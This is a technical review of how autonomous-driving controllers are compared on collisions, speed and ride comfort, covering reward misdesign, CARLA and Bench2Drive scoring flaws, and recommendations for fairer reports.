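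Whether waiting is safe depends on how the simulated road users behave. *TASC* (2026) trains a service robot to move through crowds and penalizes running out of time as heavily as colliding. The robot rarely ran out of time, but it collided in 17.4% of runs with ten pedestrians. It had little to gain from stopping because the simulated pedestrians walk into a robot even when it is standing still, whereas real people would usually walk around it.

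A controller can be too cautious and unsafe at once. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 297 runs in which the tested vehicle had to respond to another vehicle turning left. It collided in 165 of them, with a median reaction time of 2.1 seconds. In the other 132, it kept so much distance to the side that the assessment rated it "ultra-conservative" every time. Simply making such a vehicle more cautious would lengthen the runs it already completes without a collision, and the vehicle would still react too late in many of the others.

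### What better planning can remove

A few of these conflicts follow from physics. If two cars, each 4 m long and 2 m wide, would reach the same spot at once at 10 m/s, one has to arrive at least 0.6 seconds later, because the first car needs that long to move its own length plus the width of the other. No controller can avoid this delay unless it speeds up one of the cars. The discomfort is avoidable, because a car can arrive later with almost no jerk if it starts slowing early enough.

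Better planning can also reduce discomfort without using more energy. *Optimal Lane-Free Crossing of CAVs through Intersections* (2022) compares its method with a reservation scheme for 12 CAVs, at equal energy use. Some vehicles braked at the limit of 3 m/s² under the reservation scheme, but none braked harder than 1.4 m/s² under the new method. Peak jerk was about 0.6 m/s³ in both cases, but jerk faded to zero under the new method and persisted throughout the crossing under the reservation scheme.

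Information can replace braking in the same way. The car at the blind intersection has to slow down because it can't see what is coming. If vehicles on the crossing road transmit their positions, the car can keep its speed when the road is clear and begin to slow well before the corner when it is not. This works only if every vehicle transmits, because if even one doesn't, the car has to approach slowly again.

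Researchers can repeat a test with a longer warning distance to find out whether a conflict is physical or comes from late information. In the one-second example, increasing the distance from 40 m to 90 m removes 97% of the discomfort without adding any time, so almost all of the apparent trade-off came from late information. If the results hardly change, the conflict is more likely to be physical.

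Early warning has limits, however. A plan made 150 m out may have to change when new vehicles arrive, and each revision adds jerk. Pedestrians don't transmit their plans. If one steps out 15 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the car cannot stop in time at 3 m/s², even if it reaches full braking instantly. To stop in time, it would have to brake harder or already be travelling more slowly.

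## Merging the three numbers into one score

Ranking two controllers on a Pareto front requires deciding how much extra speed justifies more collisions or a rougher ride. The formula for a combined score includes that decision, often implicitly.

### What the weights decide

The most common combined score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁ · v − w₂ · r − w₃ · J,

where v is average speed, r is the collision ratio, J is squared-jerk discomfort, and the designers of the score choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all three leaves every ranking unchanged. If w₁ is 1 per m/s and w₂ is 10 per percentage point, one extra collision per 100 vehicles costs as much as 10 m/s of average speed.

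Researchers use such sums to rank finished controllers and to train them. The sum can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning or, with its signs reversed, as the cost function in model predictive control.

The effect of each weight depends on how its number is calculated. The sum of squared jerk grows as the time step shrinks, so the same w₃ gives discomfort more influence on the score in a simulator with shorter steps.

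A reward for single trips shows how to check whether the weights are sensible. Suppose a finished trip earns 1 and staying parked earns 0. A crash halfway earns 0.5 for progress, minus a penalty of 10, which makes −9.5. If a share q of trips ends in such a crash, the average reward is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−9.5) = 1 − 10.5q.

Driving scores higher than staying parked until q reaches 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. At this value, called the indifference point, the two score the same. A car that crashes on one trip in 11 would therefore score higher than a parked car.

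With a crash penalty of P, driving stops being worthwhile when the share of trips that end in a crash reaches 1/(P + 0.5). If that point should be one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty has to be about 100,000. A penalty of 10 looks heavy next to a reward of 1 only because the scoring formula doesn't show how rare crashes should be.

### Rewards that favour crashing

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published work in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These were all 13 they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They then arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 for closer study. Only one of the 10 fully specified its reward, time step, discount factor and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the researchers.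 Collisions seemed to be impossible in one of the 10, which left nine reward functions to test.

Knox and colleagues' first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave more reward to the car that crashed.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Finished trip |
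|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a simulated town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The town reward, from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator, adds one point per metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. The roundabout reward deducts 10 points for a crash but adds up to 5 points for speed every 0.1 s step, so driving about a metre at 5 m/s offsets the crash deduction.

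Knox and colleagues had to assume some details, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave no length. These assumptions matter little for the town reward, which scores any crash after about the first two metres higher than parking. Knox and colleagues also say that one of the seven rewards should not be held to road safety standards because it comes from a car-racing video game.

The second test finds the indifference points of the two rewards that passed the first test. An indifference point is the crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same reward. The intersection reward is −10 for a crash, +1 for reaching the far side and −0.01 for every 0.2 s step. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing of about 20 m takes 4 seconds, while a parked car is penalized at every step until the 20-second time limit. Under these assumptions, driving and parking earn the same when 16.5%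 of crossings end in a crash, or one collision per 0.11 km.

That result depends on the time limit, because a parked car loses more points the longer the episode lasts. In the same paper, the car has 60 seconds when something blocks its view. If a successful crossing still took 4 seconds, driving would score higher than parking until 35% of crossings ended in a crash. That threshold would be highest in the more dangerous setting.

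The crowd reward is stricter, with an indifference point of one crash in 26 trips of 40 m, or one per 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints −516 for the crash, which leaves out a term for speed, but its final result matches the −2,342 in the table.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes in that age group by 37. None of the nine reward functions set a stricter safety standard than that. Even under the crowd reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often per kilometre would be acceptable. The comparison is rough, since crowds and intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than the average road and police reports miss minor crashes, but those differences probably don't add up to a factor of 2,000.

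### The defence of light penalties

A light penalty may be necessary for learning. An untrained controller crashes often, and if the crash penalty is large, it correctly learns to stay parked, so it never gets the practice that would make it safer. In the single-trip example, a beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −4.25 with a penalty of 10, so parking is already better. With a penalty of 100,000, parking would remain better until the controller was safer than almost any simulation could verify. This is a real risk, since TIRL-SAC, whose reward was only a collision penalty, mostly stood still.

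Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the controller currently drives, whereas the harm done by a crash does not. They suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it gradually to a fixed, realistic value as the controller improves. Training could also start from a controller that already drives fairly well. They did not test either remedy and list a demonstration as future work.

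Their correspondence suggests why the penalties were so light. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. Weights chosen this way are the ones that helped one algorithm learn, so they can favour that algorithm when it is compared with others.

A poor training reward does less harm if researchers rank the finished controllers by other measures, as most of the papers did. But it is then hard to tell whether a controller crashes because it learned badly or because it learned to maximize a poor reward.

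One way to set the weights without trial and error is to express every term in money. Knox and colleagues point out that US government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, equivalent to $11.6 million per life in 2020. If an hour of a traveller's time is worth $20, one death has the same weight as 580,000 hours of delay. At that rate, the collision penalty in Guan and colleagues' reward equals five seconds of waiting for eight vehicles, or 22 cents, not counting the bonuses lost in a crash.

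### A later review

Most of the papers covered in Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules in a plain sum. The size of each term acts as its weight, so a sum with −10 for a crash and +1 for arrival puts safety first, despite the review's objection that a plain sum gives safety and progress the same weight. However, the balance is hard to see because it depends on the sizes of the terms instead of explicit weights.

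Nine of the papers leave out comfort, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Two others penalise hard braking, which can conflict with avoiding a collision. The simplest safety term deducts the same amount however severe the crash is. None of the reviewed rewards adapts to the driving context, although the best weights may differ between a motorway and an intersection. Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for checking a reward function, the manual tests by Knox and colleagues, and they consider those tests impractical for complex traffic.

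### Multiplied penalties and the CARLA score

On CARLA's public leaderboard, driving systems follow long routes through simulated towns. A system's driving score on a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route it completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied P by a fixed number: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

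Driving further raised R in proportion to distance, but repeated infractions shrank P exponentially. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop. If each kilometre multiplies P by I on average, the score after d kilometres of a route of length L is

100 × (d/L) × Iᵈ,

which is highest at d = −1/ln I. They estimated that I was 0.43 for their own system, so it should stop after 1.18 km of a route of about 10 km.

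Zimmerlin and colleagues made the car stop after 1.5 km. On 20 validation routes, the share of the route completed fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, but the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the system had not become any better at driving. They add that no leading entry on the official test completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and infer that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not. Low completion alone can't show whether a stop was deliberate, because a car that gets stuck also stops early.

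CARLA later confirmed that participants had been ending routes on purpose to raise their scores, and changed the formula in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ nⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. The table shows the scores of a car that hits another vehicle every 2 km on a 10 km route.

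| Car stops after | Collisions | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 4 km | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 6 km | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 8 km | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 10 km | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

If infractions occur at a steady rate, the new score always rises with distance, so stopping early no longer improves it. But each further crash now reduces P by a smaller percentage. The first collision with a vehicle cuts P by 41% and the tenth by only 9%, whereas previously each one cut it by 40%.

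A car can still score higher on average by stopping just before a dangerous spot. A car that has completed 90% of its route without an infraction has 90 points. If it goes on and hits a vehicle, it finishes with 59, and if it gets through safely, it finishes with 100. Stopping therefore gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 24%. This incentive is reasonable, because the car avoids a high risk of a crash.

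Both versions of the score fail the first test by Knox and colleagues. A parked car scores zero, while a car that hits a pedestrian halfway along its route and goes no further scores 25. That may be acceptable in a competition where every system has to drive, but the score can never show that a system is too dangerous to drive at all.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different fix, which multiplies route completion by a penalty based on infractions per kilometre. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this version on CARLA's long validation routes, where the original score can fall as a car completes more of the route.

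### Pass or fail on short routes

*Bench2Drive* (2024) avoids most of the early-stopping problem by using routes of only about 150 m, each with one difficult situation. On a route that short, with a steady rate of infractions, stopping early would raise the score only for a car that hit about two vehicles per route. *Bench2Drive* uses short routes mainly to reduce the variance in scores. Under the multiplied penalties, three runs that each complete 90% of a route and run zero, one and two red lights score 90, 63 and 44.1.

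Short routes have a different weakness. Suppose the difficult situation comes halfway along the route. Under CARLA's old penalties, a car that stops safely before reaching it and stays there scores 50. A car that hits another vehicle and drives on to the end scores 60, and one that hits a pedestrian and drives on to the end also scores 50.

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that a car finishes in time without any infraction. Running a stop sign counts the same as hitting a pedestrian, because either one makes the route a failure. The two measures can rank systems differently, as they do in results that *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected from several papers.

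| System | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MomADv2, with expert guidance in training | 78.8 | 46.5% | 83.4 | 31.2 |
| Raw2Drive | 71.4 | 50.2% | Not given | Not given |
| DriveAdapter | 64.2 | 33.1% | 70.2 | 16.0 |
| MomAD | 47.9 | 18.1% | 174.9 | 51.2 |
| VAD | 42.4 | 15.0% | 157.9 | 46.0 |

MomADv2 has the higher driving score, but Raw2Drive completes more routes without an infraction. If every successful route scores 100, Raw2Drive's failed routes are worse on average, scoring 42 compared with 60 for MomADv2.

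Efficiency and comfort are separate from the driving score, and the two systems with the lowest driving scores have the highest values on both. This is partly because of how Bench2Drive calculates them. Efficiency is the car's speed as a percentage of the average speed of nearby vehicles, measured at 20 checkpoints along the route and averaged over those the car reaches. A car that drives at twice the speed of the traffic until a crash stops it a quarter of the way along the route therefore scores 200%, while one that keeps pace with the traffic to the end scores 100%.

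The average excludes routes on which the car doesn't reach the first checkpoint. It also excludes time spent standing still, because a car has to be moving to reach a checkpoint. A controller that waits a minute at an intersection between two checkpoints can therefore have the same efficiency as one that drives straight through.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that standing still raises the comfort score. This happens because *Bench2Drive* deliberately counts the time a car is blocked as smooth driving. MomAD's comfort score of 51.2 therefore doesn't show that it gives a gentler ride than MomADv2, which scored 31.2, since MomAD fails 82% of its routes and may spend more time stuck.

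According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), NAVSIM multiplies penalties for breaking rules, such as colliding or leaving the road, by a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort. A penalty factor of zero makes the whole score zero, however fast the vehicle travels. Comfort has little effect on recent rankings, because all nine systems that Song and colleagues compare on the first version of the benchmark score 100 for comfort.

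### Four rules applied to the same controllers

The rule for merging the numbers can decide the winner even when nobody disputes the measurements. Suppose three controllers have these results:

| Controller | Collision ratio | Average speed | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 5 m/s | 2 m²/s⁵ |
| Middle | 0.1% | 10 m/s | 4 m²/s⁵ |
| Fast | 1% | 12 m/s | 12 m²/s⁵ |

All three are on the Pareto front. The next table shows which one ranks first under four kinds of rule. The weighted sum deducts 0.1 m/s per unit of discomfort, and the multiplied score is average speed multiplied by 0.6 once for each collision.

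| Rule | Setting | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One percentage point of collisions costs 1 m/s | Fast |
| Weighted sum | It costs 10 m/s | Middle |
| Weighted sum | It costs 100 m/s | Cautious |
| Multiplied penalties | Test with 1,000 vehicles | Middle |
| Multiplied penalties | Test with 2,000 vehicles | Cautious |
| Fastest controller within a collision limit | Limit of 0.1% | Middle |
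| Fastest controller within a collision limit | Limit of 0.05% | Cautious |
| Strict priority for safety | None | Cautious |

A weighted sum hides how heavily collisions count against speed and comfort, and readers who see only the total can't tell whether a high score comes from safety or from speed. Some compromises also can't get the top score under any weights. If the middle controller had a collision ratio of 0.6% and a speed of 9 m/s, it would still be on the Pareto front. Leaving comfort aside, it would outscore the cautious controller only if a percentage point of collisions counted for less than 6.7 m/s of speed, and the fast one only if it counted for more than 7.5 m/s, and no weight meets both conditions.

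Multiplying a score by a penalty for each collision makes it depend on the length of the test, and the score alone doesn't show this. With twice as many vehicles, the middle controller has two collisions instead of one and its score falls from 6.0 to 3.6, although its collision ratio is unchanged.

A limit makes clear what is acceptable, but a pass or fail result doesn't show how close each controller came to it. Chance can also decide the result. A controller whose true collision ratio is exactly 0.1% would have two or more collisions among 1,000 vehicles, and so fail the 0.1% limit, in 26% of tests.

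Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, compares collision ratios first, average speed only if those tie, and discomfort only if the speeds also tie. It needs no weights, but it ignores how much speed a controller gives up to avoid collisions. If the cautious controller had one collision in a million crossings, a car that never entered the intersection would rank above it. A single chance collision can also decide the ranking.

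One remedy is to give each objective a threshold, below which differences don't matter. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an urban driving controller that uses such thresholds to rank lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and the method cannot treat two objectives as equally important. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend Rulebooks instead, which arrange driving rules in a graph of priorities and select the action that breaks the rules least, given those priorities. The priorities can come partly from data, but ranking comfort above a traffic rule is still a designer's judgement.

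Another approach leaves the weights open until after training. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can train a set of controllers, each for different weights, and a user then picks one, for instance when fuel prices change. Knox and colleagues note that the user still needs to check the weights at that stage, and the indifference point works there too. In the three-controller example, someone who chooses the fast controller over the middle one accepts nine more collisions per 1,000 vehicles and a rougher ride in exchange for a 2 m/s higher average speed.

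## How comparisons between control algorithms mislead

Reporting collisions, speed and discomfort separately avoids having to choose weights, but readers who compare one number at a time can still prefer the wrong controller. In the results that Wu and colleagues published in 2021, for example, the controller with the smoothest ride is also the one that crashes.

### Smooth rides and many crashes

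Wu and colleagues ran three experiments. They first compared a neural network, trained to imitate hand-written collision-avoidance rules, with the rules and with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They then merged networks from four intersections into one, weighting each in proportion to its intersection's traffic demand. Finally, they tested whether vehicles could upload fewer training examples by discarding those the network already handled well. The table gives the results of the third experiment, with the ratio of the two discomfort scores added.

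| Share of training examples discarded | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ratio, network alone | 36% | 39% | 44% | 42% |
| Collision ratio, network plus rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average speed, network alone | 12.22 m/s | 12.06 m/s | 12.06 m/s | 12.24 m/s |
| Average speed, network plus rules | 12.21 m/s | 12.21 m/s | 12.19 m/s | 12.26 m/s |
| Discomfort, network alone | 21.55 | 13.08 | 11.11 | 23.85 |
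| Discomfort, network plus rules | 137.15 | 113.23 | 108.83 | 130.83 |
| Discomfort ratio | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 5.5 |

The network alone looks 5.5 to 9.8 times better on discomfort and about equal on speed, yet it is useless as a driver.

The speeds are so similar partly because the simulator confines vehicles to between 6 and 13 m/s. Avoiding a crash in this test also requires only a short delay. The vehicles are only 2 m long, so two of them on crossing paths at 12 m/s need to be a third of a second apart. Delaying every vehicle by that much would lower average speed by about 0.3 m/s.

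The table has no column for a network trained on all the examples, so readers cannot tell how much discarding some of them worsens performance. It also has no row for the rules alone, although Wu and colleagues plot the rules' performance in the first experiment. Discomfort falls and then rises as the discarded share grows, which may only be variation between training runs.

Wu and colleagues do not state the demand for this test. In the first experiment, only the network trained in light traffic had any collisions, and it had few. Discarding 1% of the examples seems unlikely to have raised the collision ratio to 36% by itself, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the demand or whether the rules were helping.

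### Why avoiding crashes adds jerk

The rules cause most of the jerk when they make a vehicle react to danger. They add up three safety values, based on the distance to the nearest vehicle, the time to collision with it and the acceleration of the vehicle in front. Dividing the total by three gives the acceleration in m/s². The value for time to collision is +2 when the time is above one second. Below one second it is

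−(1.5 / tanh t)²,

where t is the time to collision and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. At t = 1 this gives −3.9. The total therefore drops by 5.9 when the time to collision falls below one second, and the acceleration drops by almost 2 m/s² in a single time step.

Averaging the rules' output with the network's halves this jump to about 1 m/s². Over a time step of 0.1 s, that is a jerk of 9.8 m/s³, which adds 96 to the vehicle's sum of squared jerk. The jump back when the danger passes adds another 96. The reported scores of 109 to 137 would be consistent with 57% to 71% of vehicles reacting once in this way. The real pattern is certainly more complicated, because the other two safety values also change and the limit of 3 m/s² makes some jumps smaller.

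The network is smoother because it was trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and that of the rules, which favours gradual changes over sudden jumps. Its training data came from traffic controlled by the rules, so the data included few of the situations that the network's own small errors lead to. This probably contributes to its crashes.

Wu and colleagues summarise the pattern as "Models with higher collision rates are more conservative". "Conservative" usually describes a controller that leaves large gaps and crashes less, but here it makes sense only if it means that the controller changes its acceleration very little.

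The low discomfort score also depends on leaving out the crash itself. If a simulator cut a crashed vehicle's speed by 5 m/s within one step of 0.1 s, the acceleration would jump to −50 m/s² and back to zero. These two jerks of 500 m/s³ would add 500,000 to the vehicle's sum of squared jerks. One such vehicle in 5,000 would raise the average by 100, about as much as all the braking caused by the rules.

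### Vehicles that have crashed

Wu and colleagues do not state what happens to vehicles after they collide. If the vehicles keep driving through each other, the discomfort score covers complete trips. If the simulator deletes them, their trips are shorter and contribute less jerk.

Assuming that crashed vehicles contributed no jerk gives an upper limit on how much crashes could have lowered the average. With 5% of examples discarded, if the collision ratio counts vehicles, 44% of the network's vehicles crashed and the other 56% would average 11.11/0.56 = 19.8. The network plus rules averages 109, about 5.5 times as much. But if the ratio counts two-vehicle crashes, only 12% of vehicles did not crash, and they would average 93, close to the 109 for the network plus rules. With 10% of examples discarded, the same calculation gives 149 for the network alone, which is worse than the 131 for the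 network plus rules.

Calculating discomfort only for vehicles that did not crash can still make a controller that fails to brake look more comfortable. Suppose 100 vehicles cross an intersection, and 40 of them will crash into each other unless they brake. A trip with braking adds 200 to the sum of squared jerk, and a trip without braking adds 10. A controller that always brakes when necessary averages 86 per vehicle. One that never brakes averages 10, and excluding the 40 crashed vehicles leaves that average unchanged. Comparing the other 60 vehicles under both controllers would show no difference in comfort, because those vehicles never needed to brake.

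### Would passengers notice?

If Wu and colleagues applied their formula as printed, with steps of 0.1 s, the root-mean-square jerk is 0.3 to 0.4 m/s³ for the network alone and 0.9 to 1.1 m/s³ for the network plus rules. Squared jerk is 5.5 to 9.8 times as high with the rules, but root-mean-square jerk is only 2.3 to 3.1 times as high.

The difference is about 0.6 m/s³. Horn and colleagues cite 0.53 m/s³ as the smallest difference in jerk that people notice, so passengers might be just able to feel it. But that threshold applies to jerk during a braking manoeuvre, and an average over a whole trip can hide a few much larger jolts. Passengers would probably notice if most of the jerk came from one or two jumps of 1 m/s² in acceleration.

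The Delft experiment suggests that passengers would hardly mind the jerk itself, since a change of 0.6 m/s³ in peak jerk would shift ratings on its seven-point discomfort scale by only about 0.03 points. Peak acceleration mattered far more in that experiment, but Wu and colleagues do not list it.

### One setting per controller

Most papers test each controller at a single operating point. This can reverse a ranking even if no vehicle goes missing. Suppose two controllers can each be adjusted to be more or less cautious:

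| Collision ratio | Discomfort, controller P | Discomfort, controller Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 90 |
| 1% | 30 | 45 |
| 5% | 10 | 15 |

If controller P causes a third less discomfort than controller Q at every collision ratio, a paper that tests P at its most cautious setting and Q at its middle one could still report discomfort of 60 for P and 45 for Q.

In Wu and colleagues' controller, the rules' share of the final acceleration can be set anywhere from 0% to 100%, but their table covers only 0% and 50%. At 20%, each jump in acceleration caused by the rules would be 40% as large as at 50% and would add only 16% as much squared jerk, but vehicles would also brake less in an emergency. Finding out how small the rules' share can be before crashes return would require testing several shares.

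Bai and colleagues compared several ways to fine-tune the same planner. Online reinforcement learning, in which the planner practises in a simulator that responds to it, gave a collision rate of 1.89% and an average speed of 8.61 m/s. Offline reinforcement learning, without that practice, gave 2.18% and 8.98 m/s. Bai and colleagues prefer the online version for its balance of safety and speed, but their results do not show which version would be faster at the same collision rate.

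The operating point can also depend on when training stops. In one left-turn scene from Bai and colleagues, the planner yields cautiously after one million training steps, which prevents a crash but slows traffic. After ten million steps, it still avoids the crash and drives more decisively.

### Baselines that nobody tuned

A new controller can look good because its competitor is badly set up. Guan and colleagues report that their learned controller made an intersection 4.5 times as efficient as model predictive control (MPC) did. Eight vehicles took 5.3 seconds on average to cross under the learned controller and 24.1 seconds under MPC. They took the MPC settings from the paper that introduced it. MPC's target speed was 8 m/s, while vehicles could drive at up to 10 m/s, but this difference can explain a factor of at most 1.25.

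The penalty for collision risk probably matters more. A stationary car adds (0 − 8)² = 64 per time step to the MPC cost function, while two cars that are both 16 m from the point where their paths cross add 77 in risk. The optimiser therefore tends to stop cars well before the conflict zone, as Guan and colleagues observed. A lower risk penalty would let cars pass closer together, with less delay and more danger. Their result shows that the learned controller is faster than one very cautious setting of MPC. The comparison also measures only time, although the MPC cost function penalises hard acceleration and the learned controller's reward does not.

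The comparison between Yu and colleagues' roadside system and Autoware is similarly lopsided. Autoware failed in 5.31% of episodes and the roadside system in 0.01%, but the roadside system has a bird's-eye view of the intersection, and its controller was fine-tuned in the simulated intersection used for the test. Autoware is a general-purpose driving system, and Yu and colleagues do not report tuning it.

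Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a similar system on a university campus in Tokyo and again compared it with a conventional one. With the roadside system, the vehicle stopped 8.5 m short of pedestrians, waited less and finished its trip sooner. In both studies, the system that performed better had better information as well as a different controller. Measuring the controller's contribution would require giving the conventional system the same roadside information.

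Some papers compare a method only with simpler versions of itself. *Cooperative Decision-Making for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* (Liu, Hang and colleagues, 2024) starts from an established learning algorithm, adds a mechanism that picks out the most relevant vehicles, and then adds a module that corrects dangerous actions. Its two baselines are the original algorithm and the version with only the first addition. These comparisons show whether each addition helps, but not whether the full method is better than a well-tuned conventional controller.

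*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* uses a fairer design, in which four learning methods solve the same task with networks of the same size. Each method is trained five times from different random starting points. The best version from each run is chosen on 500 starting situations and tested on 4,000 others, which prevents a lucky choice from inflating the result.

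The study also calculates a reference solution for every situation with a slow search method that knows how all the vehicles will move. This solution never collides, so every collision by a learned controller was avoidable. Without this reference, a reader could not rule out that some starting situations made a collision inevitable. The reference has an unfair advantage over the learned controllers, but it is meant to show how much they could still improve.

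### Traffic that was not in the training

The network that Wu and colleagues trained in light traffic had collisions in heavy traffic, probably because its training included few of the close encounters that are routine there. At 300 vehicles per lane per hour, 15% of the gaps between arriving vehicles are shorter than two seconds, compared with 69% at 2,100. The controller trained by reinforcement learning had the same weakness to a greater degree.

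A difference in traffic demand can also make identical controllers appear to perform differently. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a network of 14 intersections, some with traffic lights and others where automated vehicles control the flow. Collision rates were generally lower with 5,911 vehicles than with 7,897. They also fell when vehicles drove straight on instead of turning left. Wu and colleagues, for example, test their controller only on straight paths, so their collision ratio is not comparable with that of a paper that includes turns.

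Tests on unfamiliar traffic are useful as long as the report labels them as such. A controller that does well only at the traffic demand it was trained for may be fine for one intersection, but its advantage there is little evidence of how it would compare at others.

### Different simulators

A single simulator setting can determine how much better one method looks than another. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares two driving models in six-second simulations of a busy intersection in Frankfurt. One was trained only on recordings, and the other was also trained in simulation, where its own actions affected what happened next. The table shows how often each model collided, depending on how long it followed a plan before making a new one.

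| Time between plans | Trained on recordings | Trained in simulation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 1.43% | 1.31% | 8% |
| 2 s | 3.19% | 1.33% | 58% |
| 1 s | 10.13% | 2.08% | 79% |
| 0.5 s | 14.04% | 5.81% | 59% |

When the models replan every six seconds, each one plans only once, from a recorded starting situation. At shorter intervals, it also has to plan from positions that its own earlier plans led to, so its errors accumulate. An evaluation with a six-second interval would therefore show the two models to be almost equally safe, while one with a one-second interval would show that simulation training cuts collisions by four fifths.

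The surrounding traffic has a similar effect. In Li and colleagues' simulator, the driving system UniAD scored 0.44 out of 1. Its score rose to 0.59 when a few simple car-following vehicles replaced the usual traffic, and fell to 0.37 when the simulator stopped repairing its camera images. UniAD did not change between tests. If two papers test different controllers in different simulators, a gap of 0.2 between the scores may therefore come entirely from the simulators.

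### Training on the metric that is reported

A controller trained to do well on a metric will usually score better on it than one that was not. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned their planner with a reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Their main metrics were collision rate, off-road rate and average speed, and all three improved after fine-tuning. The two metrics without a reward got worse. The average distance from the recorded human path rose from 1.28 to 1.36 m, and the rate of physically implausible movements, such as acceleration above 6 m/s², rose from 0.25% to 0.32%.

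Bai and colleagues correctly argue that the increase in implausible movements is small. Rewarding a planner for not crashing is sensible, but it means the collision rate is no longer an independent check on safety, especially in comparisons with methods trained to imitate human drivers. A metric that was not rewarded in training, such as post-encroachment time, would show whether the planner keeps a safe distance or only just avoids contact. None of the five metrics measures jerk, so the effect on passenger comfort is unknown.

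Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because their network learns to copy the rules and receives no reward for collisions, speed or discomfort. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, compare their controllers partly by the reward collected during training. That reward adds up points for crashes (−10), arrivals (+5) and speed, so it has the weaknesses of any weighted sum.

### Percentages without a starting point

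Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that imitation learning reduces discomfort by 55.71%, and that merging the networks reduces it by a further 41.37%. The text gives neither the discomfort scores behind these percentages nor the traffic demand at which they were measured. The 55.71% reduction compares the network with the rules. It is a real gain in comfort if the two were equally safe in that test, but if the network crashed more, some of the gain came from braking too little.

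A percentage improvement can also hide which measures were combined to calculate it. Bai and colleagues report safety improvements of 10.47% to 28.26% over four other methods. These figures match the reductions in the sum of the collision and off-road rates, which was 3.25% for their planner, 3.63% for the best competitor and 4.53% for the worst. Their planner's collision rate alone was 1.89%, which is 10% lower than the best competitor's 2.10%.

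Whether a gap of 0.21 percentage points is reliable depends on how much the results vary. The standard deviation across repeated evaluations was 0.12 points for the planner and 0.10 for the competitor. If each average came from five evaluations, the gap would be about three times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. With one evaluation each, the evidence would be weak. In either case, repeated evaluations of a single trained planner don't show how much the results would change if it were trained again.

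Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not state how many vehicles they simulated. With 300 independent vehicles per test, the difference between collision ratios of 36% and 44% would be borderline statistically significant.

### What a fair report contains

A better version of the test by Wu and colleagues would vary the share of the rules from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, at each of their four levels of demand. If 3,000 independent vehicles crossed without a collision, the rule of three would put the true collision ratio below about 0.1%. At 2,100 vehicles per lane per hour, 3,000 vehicles arrive in about 21 minutes of simulated time, and at 300 they arrive in two and a half hours. Vehicles in the same run are not independent, so the test would need more than 3,000, spread over many separate runs. Among the settings that stayed below the limit, the best would be the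 one with the least discomfort, if average speeds were similar.

For comparisons between controllers in general, a fair report contains:

- The formula and unit of each metric, the time step, any filter applied to acceleration, and whether a crash between two vehicles counts once or twice.
- What the simulator does with vehicles that crash or never finish, and how these enter the averages for speed and discomfort.
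- The road length, speed limits, turning movements and demand levels, with a note on which of them also occurred in training.
- The same random arrivals for every controller, and several training runs for each learned one.
- At least one conventional baseline that receives the same information and as much tuning as the new method. If the new method is built on a set of rules, the rules alone should be a baseline too.
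- Results for several settings of each controller, plotted as a trade-off curve.
- Comparisons of discomfort only between settings with similar collision ratios, at the same demand.
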